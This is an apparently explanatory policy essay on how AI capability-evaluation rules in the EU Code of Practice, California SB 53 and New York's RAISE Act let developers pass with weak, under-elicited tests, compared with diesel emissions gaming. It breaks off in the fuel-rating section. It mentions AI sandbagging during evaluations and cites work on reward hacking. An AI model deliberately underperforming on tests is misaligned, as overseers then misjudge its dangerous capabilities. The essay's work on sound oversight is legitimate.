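# Writing AI Evaluation Requirements That the Cheapest Test Cannot Satisfy

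## What an evaluation requirement fixes and what it leaves open

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluators give the system tasks, record its answers or actions, and score them. Developers and regulators use the scores to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and companies that buy AI use them to judge whether it can take over particular jobs, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes. The evaluations that matter most for safety test for dangerous capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual targets: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge with harmful uses, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomous action.

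Laws, industry codes, technical standards and company safety policies now call for these tests. An *evaluation requirement* is the passage that orders an evaluation or sets out what it must show. An *evaluation protocol* is the full procedure that the evaluator carries out. It covers the tasks, prompts, tools, budgets, number of attempts, scoring and stopping rule. A requirement may be one sentence long, but a protocol involves dozens of decisions. The developer of the model under test usually makes the ones that the requirement leaves out.

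### A score belongs to a model and a set-up

The quickest kind of evaluation is a quiz, in which evaluators prompt the model with hundreds of questions and software scores the answers. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes this method based on months of use at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Cybersecurity evaluators often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Software can score these too, because the model either finds the string or doesn't.

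Human uplift experiments take far more work. Evaluators compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without that help. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes these experiments as expensive and methodologically difficult, but valuable as evidence of how much a model lowers the skill an attacker needs.

In any of these formats, the same model can do better with a carefully written prompt or a web browser. A *scaffold* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can work through a long task instead of answering once. When the same software also runs the test, people call it a harness. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, may also improve performance. *Elicitation* is the use of such methods to get a model to show what it can do. UK AISI's *A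 structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives its aim as uncovering the full range of what people could use a model to achieve. A *test mechanism* is any specific way of eliciting or measuring what a model can do, such as fine-tuning, tool access, repeated attempts or a controlled trial with human users.

Goemans and colleagues describe a thorough effort, in which evaluators set some tasks aside for practice and try prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on them. They repeat this until no failure looks spurious and more work brings little improvement. Evaluators who stop well short of that point risk *under-elicitation*, a result that understates what the model can do. The gains from this work can be dramatic, but their size must be measured separately for each method.

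"The model scored 12% on the cyber test" is an incomplete statement unless it also gives the prompt, the tools and the number of tries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. That case concerns refusals more than skill, but it also shows how results depend on the set-up. The set-up can also change after the test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers the possibility that, after release, outsiders discover an elicitation technique that works through ordinary access to the model. Users would then suddenly have capabilities that no safety test had covered.

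### Claim, procedure and evidence

A requirement can specify the claim a developer has to establish, the procedure for testing it, or the evidence the developer has to hand over. Drafters easily confuse these, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains requirements of all three kinds.

Goemans and colleagues offer a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. Safety cases have long been used in nuclear energy, aviation and railways. The template starts with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. No single test can settle that, so the template breaks it into narrower claims. One is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The template tests this claim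 with proxy tasks, in this case two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, with a pass mark matched to the apprentice's level. An evaluator can directly observe only that this model, in this set-up, scored below the mark.

Each step down needs its own support. The tasks have to resemble the real activity, the pass mark has to separate real levels of skill, and the evaluators must not have under-elicited the model's capabilities. A good protocol and a poor one can lead to the same statement about the same threshold but differ entirely in how well they support these steps.

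If a requirement fixes only the top claim, such as "the developer shall show that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk," the developer chooses both the test procedure and the evidence. A requirement that fixes procedure could name test mechanisms or set *minimums*, which are the lowest permitted values for settings such as tokens (the units of text a model processes), attempts, working days or model access. A requirement about evidence could call for transcripts of every run, a log of the elicitation work, and a *positive control*, which is a trial on a case where the capability is known to be present, to check that the test can detect it.

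Specifying one of these does little to settle the others. A developer can follow a demanding procedure but test the wrong ability. An outside reader with full transcripts may see at once that the test was weak, yet be unable to point to a requirement it violated.

### Performance standards and design standards

Regulators in other fields have argued for decades over how much of a firm's method to prescribe. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) describes a workshop at which US officials and academics defined a *performance standard* as one that specifies the required outcome and leaves the means to the regulated firm. A *design standard* specifies how the firm must comply.

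Their railway example shows that a rule can specify an outcome loosely or tightly. A rule may require that plants beside the track not become a fire hazard or block the view, or it may require that they stay at least three feet away. Both are performance standards, since the railway decides how to clear the plants. A rule that named the cutting equipment and the dates would be a design standard. The participants treated the two types as ends of a spectrum with many options in between, including what AI drafters might call an *equivalence clause*. Such a clause names a method but lets a firm use a different one if it demonstrates comparable results.

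In later slides, Coglianese also distinguishes rules aimed at one contributor to a problem from rules aimed at the whole problem. "Show that the model poses no unacceptable risk" is an outcome rule about the whole problem, in the same category as a general duty of care. "Show that the model solves fewer than 20% of these tasks" is much narrower, but it still does not determine the test.

The case for performance standards is mostly about cost. In *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese explain that these standards let firms choose the least costly way to comply and leave room for new technology. They add that US presidential orders have told agencies to prefer such standards wherever feasible, but warn that they know of no systematic study comparing them with prescriptive standards on the same problem. One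 of their cautionary examples is New Zealand's building code, which set requirements for durability and stability but not for weatherproofing. According to one study, builders used cheaper materials that met the code but did not keep out rain, and as many as tens of thousands of homes rotted.

A larger difficulty in applying this to AI evaluations is that the argument for leaving the means open assumes somebody can measure the end. A factory can choose its own filter because a monitor in the smokestack measures the emissions, so a cheap filter that fails will be detected. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe largely agreed that performance standards work well when regulators can measure and verify actual performance, and that trouble starts when they have to rely on predictions.

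An *outcome-only requirement* for an AI evaluation specifies what the developer must show and lets the developer choose the procedure. A factory under an outcome-only emissions limit can choose its filter, but an AI developer choosing an evaluation procedure is like a factory choosing the monitor that measures its own emissions. Requiring a specific instrument doesn't guarantee honesty, as diesel emissions testing showed, but it at least means that everyone is measured with the same one.

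This also weakens the usual objection to design standards. A rule that prescribes fine-tuning or tool access in a test constrains how a developer measures its model but does not directly affect how it builds one. The objection still partly applies, because measurement methods also improve and a rule can keep a poor one in use.

### The asymmetry of inability claims

Most dangerous-capability evaluations are used to support an *inability claim*, the claim that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, or cannot do it well enough to cross a threshold. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) uses a demanding version, in which the model could not perform the action even with sufficient motivation and no other obstacles. An inability claim differs from a claim that safeguards would stop the model, or that the model could do the thing but reliably would not. Goemans and colleagues built their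 template on inability because it offers the simplest and best understood argument for safety. In 2024 they observed that developers largely relied on this argument, often without stating it explicitly.

In such a test, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into the practice system has shown that it can, barring a leaked answer or a broken scorer. A model that fails may lack the skill, but the prompt may also have been confusing, a tool may have crashed, or the budget may have run out too soon. The model may even have performed below its ability, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. The strength of a claim that a model lacks a capability therefore depends on how thoroughly the evaluators ruled out these other explanations. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* states that dangerous-capability evaluations assume the model is doing the task as well as it can.

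A weak test costs the developer less and is more likely to give the answer the developer wants. Goemans and colleagues list a version of this problem among the ways a safety case can fail: evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the system does badly, possibly because of commercial pressure to deploy.

A company that wants to advertise its model has every reason to invest in better prompts, better tools and more attempts, because a low score would reduce its sales. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the parties that create and sell AI also play a key role in designing evaluations, and that evaluations serve as marketing, as governance and as evidence for or against regulation. A coding score in a launch announcement and a hacking score in a safety report can therefore reflect very different amounts of effort, even when they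 describe the same model in the same month. Someone judging the safety report can look at the protocol behind the advertised score to get a fair idea of what the developer knows how to do when it wants a high number.

### A model of the developer's choice

A small model makes the incentive easier to work with. Suppose that the developer looks at the protocols that the text permits and picks the one with the lowest sum of two items, the cost of the test and the expected loss from an unwelcome result:

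total = C + (q × L)

C is the cost of running the protocol, q is the chance that the result crosses the threshold, and L is the developer's loss if it does, from delayed release, extra safeguards and lost business. The *cheapest compliant test* is the permitted protocol with the lowest C.

The numbers in this example are invented. A rule requires the developer to show that its model succeeds at fewer than 20% of a set of attack tasks. Reaching 20% would cost the developer $5 million. The rule's wording permits three protocols, and the developer already has a good idea from informal trials what result each would produce, so q is either 0 or 1.

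| Permitted protocol | Test cost | Reported success | Crosses 20%? | Loss from the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt: no tools, one attempt | $2,000 | 5% | No | $0 | $2,000 |
| Basic agent: tools and a simple scaffold | $60,000 | 18% | No | $0 | $60,000 |
| Full effort: fine-tuning, tuned scaffold, many attempts | $400,000 | 40% | Yes | $5,000,000 | $5,400,000 |

The developer runs the bare prompt and reports a score of 5%. The report is accurate and complies with the rule, even though the model can do 40% of the tasks.

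Suppose the drafter notices this and adds a sentence that rules out the bare prompt. The developer then uses the basic agent, which costs thirty times as much, and reports 18%. That is more than triple the earlier score, but the verdict is the same. The developer would report the 40% only if the text excluded the basic agent too. A drafter who rules out the weakest test therefore still has to check which side of the threshold the next weakest one falls on.

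A stricter threshold is no substitute for ruling out the bare prompt. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds as a defence against capabilities that evaluators miss. In the example, a threshold of 15% makes no difference while the bare prompt is allowed, because the bare prompt scores only 5%. Once the bare prompt is ruled out, the basic agent's 18% exceeds the stricter threshold. The basic agent still costs less in total than full effort ($5.06 million against $5.4 million), so the developer runs it and reports a result that triggers the safeguards.

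Developers seldom know their results so exactly. If the threshold is again 20% and the chances of crossing it are 1%, 30% and 90%, the totals become $52,000, $1.56 million and $4.9 million, in the same order as before. The price of the test now hardly matters. If a government paid for the full-effort protocol, the protocol's total would fall only to $4.5 million, still far above the bare prompt's $52,000. Subsidies help developers who want to run the better test but cannot afford it, but they don't give other developers a reason to want the result.

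The developer's ranking of the three protocols reverses when it can advertise the results. Suppose the protocols measure ordinary programming tasks, and a reported score of 5% brings in no extra sales, 18% brings in $100,000, and 40% brings in $2 million. After test costs, the developer loses $2,000 with the bare prompt, gains $40,000 with the basic agent, and gains $1.6 million with full effort, so it runs the $400,000 full-effort test even if no rule requires it.

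One objection is that developers also lose if they miss something, through lawsuits, lost trust or actual harm, and that many of them care about harm for its own sake. The model can account for this. In the case where the developer knows its results, suppose there is a 10% chance that an outsider later demonstrates the 40%, at a cost to the developer of F. The expected cost of the bare prompt is then $2,000 plus a tenth of F, while full effort still costs $5.4 million. Full effort becomes the better choice only if F exceeds roughly $54 million, or about $10.8 million if the chance of discovery is 50%. If F is the same however hard the developer tried, it gives the developer no reason to move from the bare prompt to the basic agent, because the expected loss from discovery is the same for both.

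Formal work on related problems suggests the same conclusion, although none of it models the choice of a test protocol. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study a market in which governments set outcome targets and private regulators check AI companies against them. In their model, some companies develop safely only if they see that the regulator has invested in good vetting. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover. Their theorem applies to developers only by analogy, but it adapts Holmström and Milgrom's older result in economics that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. A rule that covers the reported score but not the elicitation behind it encourages that kind of shift.

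A weak rule may also be worse than no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a low minimum safety standard that applies only to firms that adapt a general-purpose model for particular uses. The original developer can then spend less on safety, knowing that those firms must meet the standard anyway, and the final product can end up less safe than it would be without regulation. The modeled standard covers the safety of products, so the result does not transfer directly to evaluation requirements, but it raises the concern that other people may take less care because a test has taken place.

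### Weak tests without bad faith

The model predicts which test a developer runs without assuming that the developer is scheming. A team with ten days before a launch runs a protocol it can finish in that time, such as testing with the bare prompt.

Honest uncertainty about how much elicitation is enough has the same effect. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge." Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) does treat protocol design and elicitation experiments as steps that evaluators should take in automated testing. But such guidance is new, and a team that wants to do the right amount of elicitation will struggle to find out how much that is. Goemans and colleagues say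 that it depends on the attacker being considered, and that limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated ones. Ideally, they would have evaluators continue until the returns diminish. This is sensible advice, but teams tend to decide they have reached that point sooner when a deadline is close.

A participant in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe used the term "legitimate self-delusion" for a related problem, in which firms present or interpret their own data so that their approach looks sound, when a more disinterested examiner would find faults. For example, an evaluation team that expects a model to score 5% might accept that result without spending a week finding out why the model failed, but search for bugs in the scoring if the result is 40%.

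Participants at the same workshop heard that some firms, especially small ones, would rather be told exactly what to do than pay to work out how to meet a performance standard. Naming a test in the requirement spares these firms that work. It also prevents other firms from deliberately choosing to test with only a bare prompt, and the regulator doesn't have to work out which kind of firm it is dealing with.

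## Finding the cheapest test that current rules allow

A drafter can find the cheapest compliant test by reading a requirement the way a cost-cutting developer would. This reader doesn't care what the drafters had in mind and wants to do the least work that still matches the words. The method goes through the text one clause at a time:

1. Write down what the clause fixes. This means anything an outsider could check without asking for the developer's opinion, such as a number, a named technique or a document that has to exist.
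2. Write down what it leaves to judgement. "Adequate", "appropriate" and "state of the art" are the usual signs, and so are "such as" and "for example". Look each one up in the definitions, which may narrow it.
3. Note who makes that judgement first. It is nearly always the developer.
4. Describe the cheapest protocol that fits the clause, in enough detail to put a price on it.
5. Combine the clauses. A real protocol has to satisfy all of them at once, and a firm clause may rule out a shortcut that a loose one allowed.

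A regulator or court might reject the resulting reading of the rules, but the exercise still shows which words the regulator would have to rely on.

### Appendix 3 of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. These companies can voluntarily sign a Code of Practice, developed by 13 independent experts, as a way to comply (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) covers dangerous capabilities. Its chairs assumed while drafting that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Appendix 3 covers model evaluations.

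Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and it gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. The words "For example" introduce that figure, so the duty is only to give whatever time is appropriate, and a developer that allows ten days can argue that its method was routine. The 20 days also cover the whole job, so a team could spend 18 of them getting the software to work and two on elicitation. The clause doesn't set a team size either, because staffing only has to be "adequate". The cheapest test that meets the 20-day figure is therefore an existing one that two people adapt in that time.

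Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its results are accurate within the test setting, and it is reproducible if the same data and code give consistent results. A bare-prompt test can do well on both. If the model in the earlier example scores 5% every time, the result is reproducible and accurately measures what the model does with a bare prompt.

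External validity is the harder condition to meet, because the result must be a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Testing the model with prompts alone should fail this condition, since attackers also use tools. But the glossary's examples of how to show external validity mostly involve documentation, such as recording how the test environment differs from the real world. A developer could describe those differences in its report without doing anything to reduce them.

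Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, so it is the part that should rule out weak tests. It requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging. It lists adapting test-time compute (the computing power a model uses while it works on a task), rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The words "such as" introduce the list, so skipping fine-tuning does not by itself breach the appendix. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' reported elicitation with this appendix, also treats the techniques as examples.

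In Appendix 3.2, the drafters could have used the stronger word "including", which the chapter's glossary defines as introducing a "non-exhaustive set that is to be understood as the minimum required". If they had written "including fine-tuning", a test without fine-tuning would not have met the requirement as written.

How strict the requirement is therefore depends mostly on what "state of the art" means. The glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept as best. The providers therefore set the baseline among themselves, and the glossary does not specify how far above it the state of the art lies. Its definition of elicitation supports a stricter reading, because it refers to measuring the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained",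 which a bare prompt seems unlikely to do.

The same appendix then sets two firmer conditions, both introduced by "at least". The first requires developers to match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. But the developer writes the scenarios, and Measure 2.2 requires only that their number and detail be appropriate. A few good prompts are enough if the scenario involves a novice with a chatbot subscription, whereas matching a well-funded group that has stolen the model takes fine-tuning and weeks of scaffold work.

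The chapter limits this choice a little. Its descriptions of cyber and weapons risks mention both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage they can do, so a developer that considers only novices ignores part of the description. The condition is also stricter for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because misuse actors can fine-tune it themselves.

The second condition is that the test match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. Expected use includes products that the developer plans or is considering, as well as known uses of similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model. This is the strongest clause in the appendix. A company that sells a coding agent cannot satisfy it by testing the model without tools.

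The wording on access is even looser. Evaluation teams must receive "adequate" access to the model. The appendix lists deeper kinds of access, such as a model's internal activations or a "helpful-only" version, which has few or no safety measures and so rarely refuses a task. It does introduce this list with "including", but adds "as appropriate", which greatly weakens the requirement. Compute budgets must also be adequate. The appendix also requires adequate engineering support, so that teams can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is, but it does not set how many transcripts anyone has to read.

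Measure 3.2 also leaves the choice of method open. Its examples range from quick question-and-answer sets to costly human uplift studies. The methods must be appropriate for the model and the risk, and must include some open-ended testing.

### Putting the clauses together

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent and has to test it for cyber-attack capability. The developer writes one risk scenario about a novice and another about a moderately skilled criminal, both using the product through an ordinary subscription. It then picks a published set of capture-the-flag challenges and adds a day of open-ended testing.

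The evaluators run the model in the product's own scaffold, with the usual tools, and try a few prompts. They skip fine-tuning, reasoning that the people in the scenarios cannot fine-tune the model. Two engineers with three years' experience get 20 business days. The developer then describes all of this accurately in the Model Report it must give to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

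This protocol is roughly the "basic agent" in the earlier example, which scored 18% against a threshold of 20%. The specific clauses of Appendix 3 are a real improvement because they exclude the bare prompt, at least for a product of this kind, but they don't change the verdict in the example. To reject the protocol, the AI Office would have to argue that it falls below the state of the art, and the developer could probably cite a published paper in reply.

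Measure 1.2 exempts "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, from Appendix 3. Developers run these evaluations at trigger points they choose across the model's life. The exemption is sensible, since nobody can run a month-long evaluation on every intermediate version of a model. Developers must still do a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

A developer has to repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and light tests are one way it would find such grounds. But a light test that is too weak to detect a new capability gives the developer no reason to look further. Measure 7.6 also requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and resources available to it) have stayed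 the same, which a weak test can wrongly suggest.

Appendix 2 also lets a developer skip independent outside evaluators for a risk if the new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. One of the conditions is that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, which is easier to meet if the developer under-elicits it. The benchmarks must be state of the art, so the outcome again depends on how that phrase is interpreted.

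### What changed between the drafts

An earlier draft was more specific. The European Commission published the first draft in November 2024. Its drafters described it as "light in detail" and were still discussing key performance indicators (KPIs), numerical targets for measuring compliance. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed in December, with a detailed Measure 10.4 on elicitation and a long list of possible KPIs.

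| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for elicitation | Match the best-known combination of techniques, counting the company's own internal ones | "At least state-of-the-art" techniques |
| Techniques | Examples only | Examples only |
| Effort on the most severe risks | Roughly match the elicitation effort on leading non-safety research projects, with a possible target of 75% of engineering hours | No comparison with other projects |
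| Sandbagging | Strive to use methods that minimise it | Use techniques that minimise it |
| Use context | Systems that the developer plans, with licensees testing their own | Planned systems and known uses of similar models |
| Time | "Enough time" | Appropriate time, with 20 business days as an example |
| Safety margin for under-elicitation and other uncertainty | "Considerable" | "Appropriate" |

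The second draft introduced fine-tuning and scaffolding with "could include, for example", so they were never mandatory and the later drafters did not weaken that list. Losing the comparison with the company's own best work matters more. Under the second draft, a developer that had built a finely tuned scaffold to get a high coding score for its launch announcement would have found it hard to use a worse one in the hacking test, since an auditor could have compared the two protocols. Under the final text, the auditor has to establish where the forefront of the field lies, which is a much bigger job.

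The second draft also listed appropriate elicitation as an example of how to show external validity. The final glossary leaves it out, which makes it easier to treat external validity as a matter of documentation.

Losing the engineering-hours target matters less. The draft expressed it as the average percentage of hours spent on elicitation "as compared to the largest internal non-safety project", which is ambiguous. Suppose the largest project took 10,000 hours, including 1,000 on elicitation. The 75% target could then mean 7,500 hours or 750. Under either reading, slow work counts for more than fast work, and a team that automates its elicitation appears to be trying less hard. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry-friendly submission on the draft, objects that the percentage was overly prescriptive.

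A developer could easily have met some of the other KPIs with a weak test among its evaluations. One set a target for 80% of the evaluations of the highest risk tier to be state of the art. A developer with four strong evaluations and one weak one would have met it, even if the weak one was the only test of the capability that mattered. The drafters tightened this in the final text by removing the quota, so its standard applies to every evaluation in the full assessment.

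The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped the KPIs, and its chairs advised readers not to expect any in the final version. They had strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Their drafting principles included making the measures hard to circumvent, partly by avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics, and engineering hours are a proxy for good elicitation.

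The European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), gave the chairs' general reasoning that clear commitments had to be balanced against the flexibility to adapt as technology changes. LexisNexis (2025) summed up the draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. The proxy argument explains why the drafters dropped the hours target. It is a weaker reason for dropping the comparison with a company's best-known techniques, because that comparison directly assesses the quality of the protocol.

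### Duties to test and duties to describe

The Code adds detail to Article 55 of the AI Act, a short passage that requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A provider that runs no evaluation breaches Article 55, regardless of what it publishes.

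Article 55 uses the word "standardised" but does not name a standard. The third draft of the Code of Practice said the Code could serve until a harmonised standard (an official EU technical standard) is ready. Companies are also free to show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). On a reading of Article 55 alone, the cheapest test is a public benchmark, run with the software that comes with it, and a short session of documented adversarial testing.

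California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach catastrophic risk, including how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework, along with the results. The law therefore mainly requires developers to describe their testing. They must also do any testing their framework commits them to, but they decide how demanding it is when they write the framework.

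A cost-cutting developer would therefore keep its framework vague. If it promises to fine-tune every model before testing, it breaks the law by skipping this once, whereas if it promises only "appropriate capability assessments", it can hardly break that promise. The law thus gives developers a reason to leave out details of their protocols that someone judging the tests would want.

SB 53 does have a provision that might apply to the developer in the earlier example, which reported a score of 5% although its informal trials pointed to 40%. The provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Courts would have to decide whether an accurate score can be misleading in this sense, but the developer's internal records would weaken its defense. A developer that never ran the informal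 trials would face less legal risk, so the provision could also discourage companies from running them.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a stronger documentation requirement. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the amended law largely follows California's model, in which developers publish a framework and must follow it. Even the original requirement would have allowed a weak test, because a bare prompt with one attempt per task is about the easiest protocol to replicate.

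### The case for open wording

A recital in the EU Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* guards against the least demanding reading by stating that all of the chapter's measures "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". Lawyers call this purposive interpretation. The glossary supports it by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under this approach, a developer that chose its protocol to get a low score has not complied, even if the protocol fits the wording.

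The state-of-the-art duty has an advantage over fixed minimums because it rises without anyone amending the text. A token budget written into the Code in July 2025 would probably look small by now. The chapter allows less advanced methods where these can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk, which is reasonable for a model plainly too weak to be dangerous. But a developer might use a weak test to prove that a weak test was enough, and a regulator would have to reject that argument on the meaning of "conclusively".

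The reporting duties are the firmest part of the chapter. The Model Report has to describe how the evaluators elicited and scored the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Developers also have to record why they chose a particular state-of-the-art method, if they rely on it to show that they followed the Code. Developers that ran the basic agent would have to explain in writing why they considered it state of the art, which would make some uncomfortable enough to use a better method.

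All of this depends on somebody reading the report and objecting. The EU's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers, including those to request information, access models and recall them, began only a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute. During that year, only a developer's own staff decided whether its protocol served the rules' purpose and what counted as the state of the art. The reporting duties had more effect, because a weak protocol that a developer described in 2025 stays on file for a regulator to read once it has enforcement powers.

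The enforcement powers are about two months old, and their effect depends partly on staffing. When the Code came out, the chapter's chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and recommended that the office issue ongoing guidance on how to comply. Developers would learn more from a single decision on whether a named protocol met the state of the art than they do from the glossary.

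The earlier cost model shows why the wording still matters once a regulator has enforcement powers. With a 10% chance that somebody exposes the stronger capability, full effort was cheaper than the basic agent only if exposure would cost the developer more than about $53 million. Suppose that the whole cost is a fine. The regulator then has to prove both that the weak test missed something and that it broke the rule. If open wording leaves only a one-in-four chance of proving the breach, the chance of a fine falls to 2.5%, and the fine has to exceed about $214 million to make full effort cheaper. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so only a developer with turnover above roughly $7 billion could face one that large. A clause that named the test would make a breach easier to prove, so a smaller fine would be enough.

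### The cheapest readings side by side

| Requirement | Fixed | Open | Cheapest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Appendix 3.1: rigour | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility | How to show each one | A repeatable weak test, with its limits on record |
| Appendix 3.2: state-of-the-art elicitation | A duty to minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging | Techniques, attempts, budget, location of the "forefront" | A published method without fine-tuning |
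| Appendix 3.2: misuse actors | Match their elicitation capabilities | Who they are, since the developer writes the scenarios | Low-skilled attackers with ordinary access |
| Appendix 3.2: use context | Match planned products and known similar uses | How close the match has to be | The product's default scaffold and tools |
| Appendix 3.4: time and resources | A duty to provide them | "Adequate" and "appropriate" amounts, with 20 business days as an example | Two people adapting an old test for 20 days |
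| Measure 1.2: lighter-touch tests | A full assessment before market release | Trigger points and quality of the light tests | Automated tests that rarely trigger more work |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation and documented adversarial testing | Which "standardised protocols and tools" | A public benchmark and a short adversarial session |
| California SB 53 | A published framework, adherence to it, summaries of assessments | The depth of testing that the framework promises | A vague framework and an accurate summary of a weak test |
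| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |

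## How open requirements have been met in practice

The cheapest readings discussed so far are only what a cost-cutting developer could do. The best evidence of what companies do in practice comes from vehicle emissions, because researchers can compare official test results with the same vehicles' emissions on the road. There is less evidence about hiring software, and less still about frontier AI, where outsiders mostly see what developers choose to publish.

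### Diesel engines and a predictable test

In the 1990s, makers of heavy-duty truck engines had to meet a US Environmental Protection Agency emissions limit. The laboratory test averaged emissions measured at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes how manufacturers programmed their engines to run cleanly under those conditions. After some time on the open road, a truck's computer switched to settings that saved fuel but produced more nitrogen oxides. The excess emissions came to more than a million tons and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

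Seven diesel engine manufacturers settled with the US government in 1998. EPA's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement* puts the total penalty at $83.4 million and the companies' overall cost at more than $1 billion. The consent decree in EPA's archive records that Detroit Diesel denied the violations, and the case ended without a trial. The Independent Institute, which criticized the settlement as "regulation by litigation", argues that the engines conformed to EPA's dictates but not to its unwritten aim, which is a good description of minimal compliance whoever was right about the law.

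Volkswagen used the same trick in its diesel cars for nearly seven years. Its software kept emissions within the limit when the car was connected to laboratory equipment, but on the road the engines emitted more than 40 times that limit. The law expressly banned such "defeat devices". The Regulatory Review notes that regulators discovered the problem only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. Coglianese and Nash put the judgment against the company at $14.7 billion. Even such a large F (the loss if an outsider exposes the true result, in the earlier cost model) did not deter Volkswagen, presumably because discovery seemed unlikely.

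Better wording does little to prevent fabrication. In a consent decree with the truck maker Hino Motors, EPA (2026) describes allegations that the company regularly altered its emission test data for over a decade. The case covers about 105,000 highway engines from model years 2010 to 2019. If the allegations are true, Hino falsified its data rather than looking for a cheap test that satisfied the rule, and a more detailed rule might only have led it to falsify more.

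### Fuel ratings in the laboratory and on the road

Companies can also game a test without breaking its rules. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel consumption rating. That year the EU announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, calculated from that rating, and several countries soon tied car taxes to the rating too. Reynaert and Sallee (2019) report in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* that manufacturers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had left their fleets unchanged.

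The rating came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver followed a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a treadmill for cars while equipment captured the exhaust. A separate coast-down test measured aerodynamics. The rules specified the driving in detail but left the preparation of the car largely open. According to media and industry accounts, manufacturers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors, taped over seams and over-inflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to the speeds in the cycle. Manufacturers paid the outside facilities that ran the tests.

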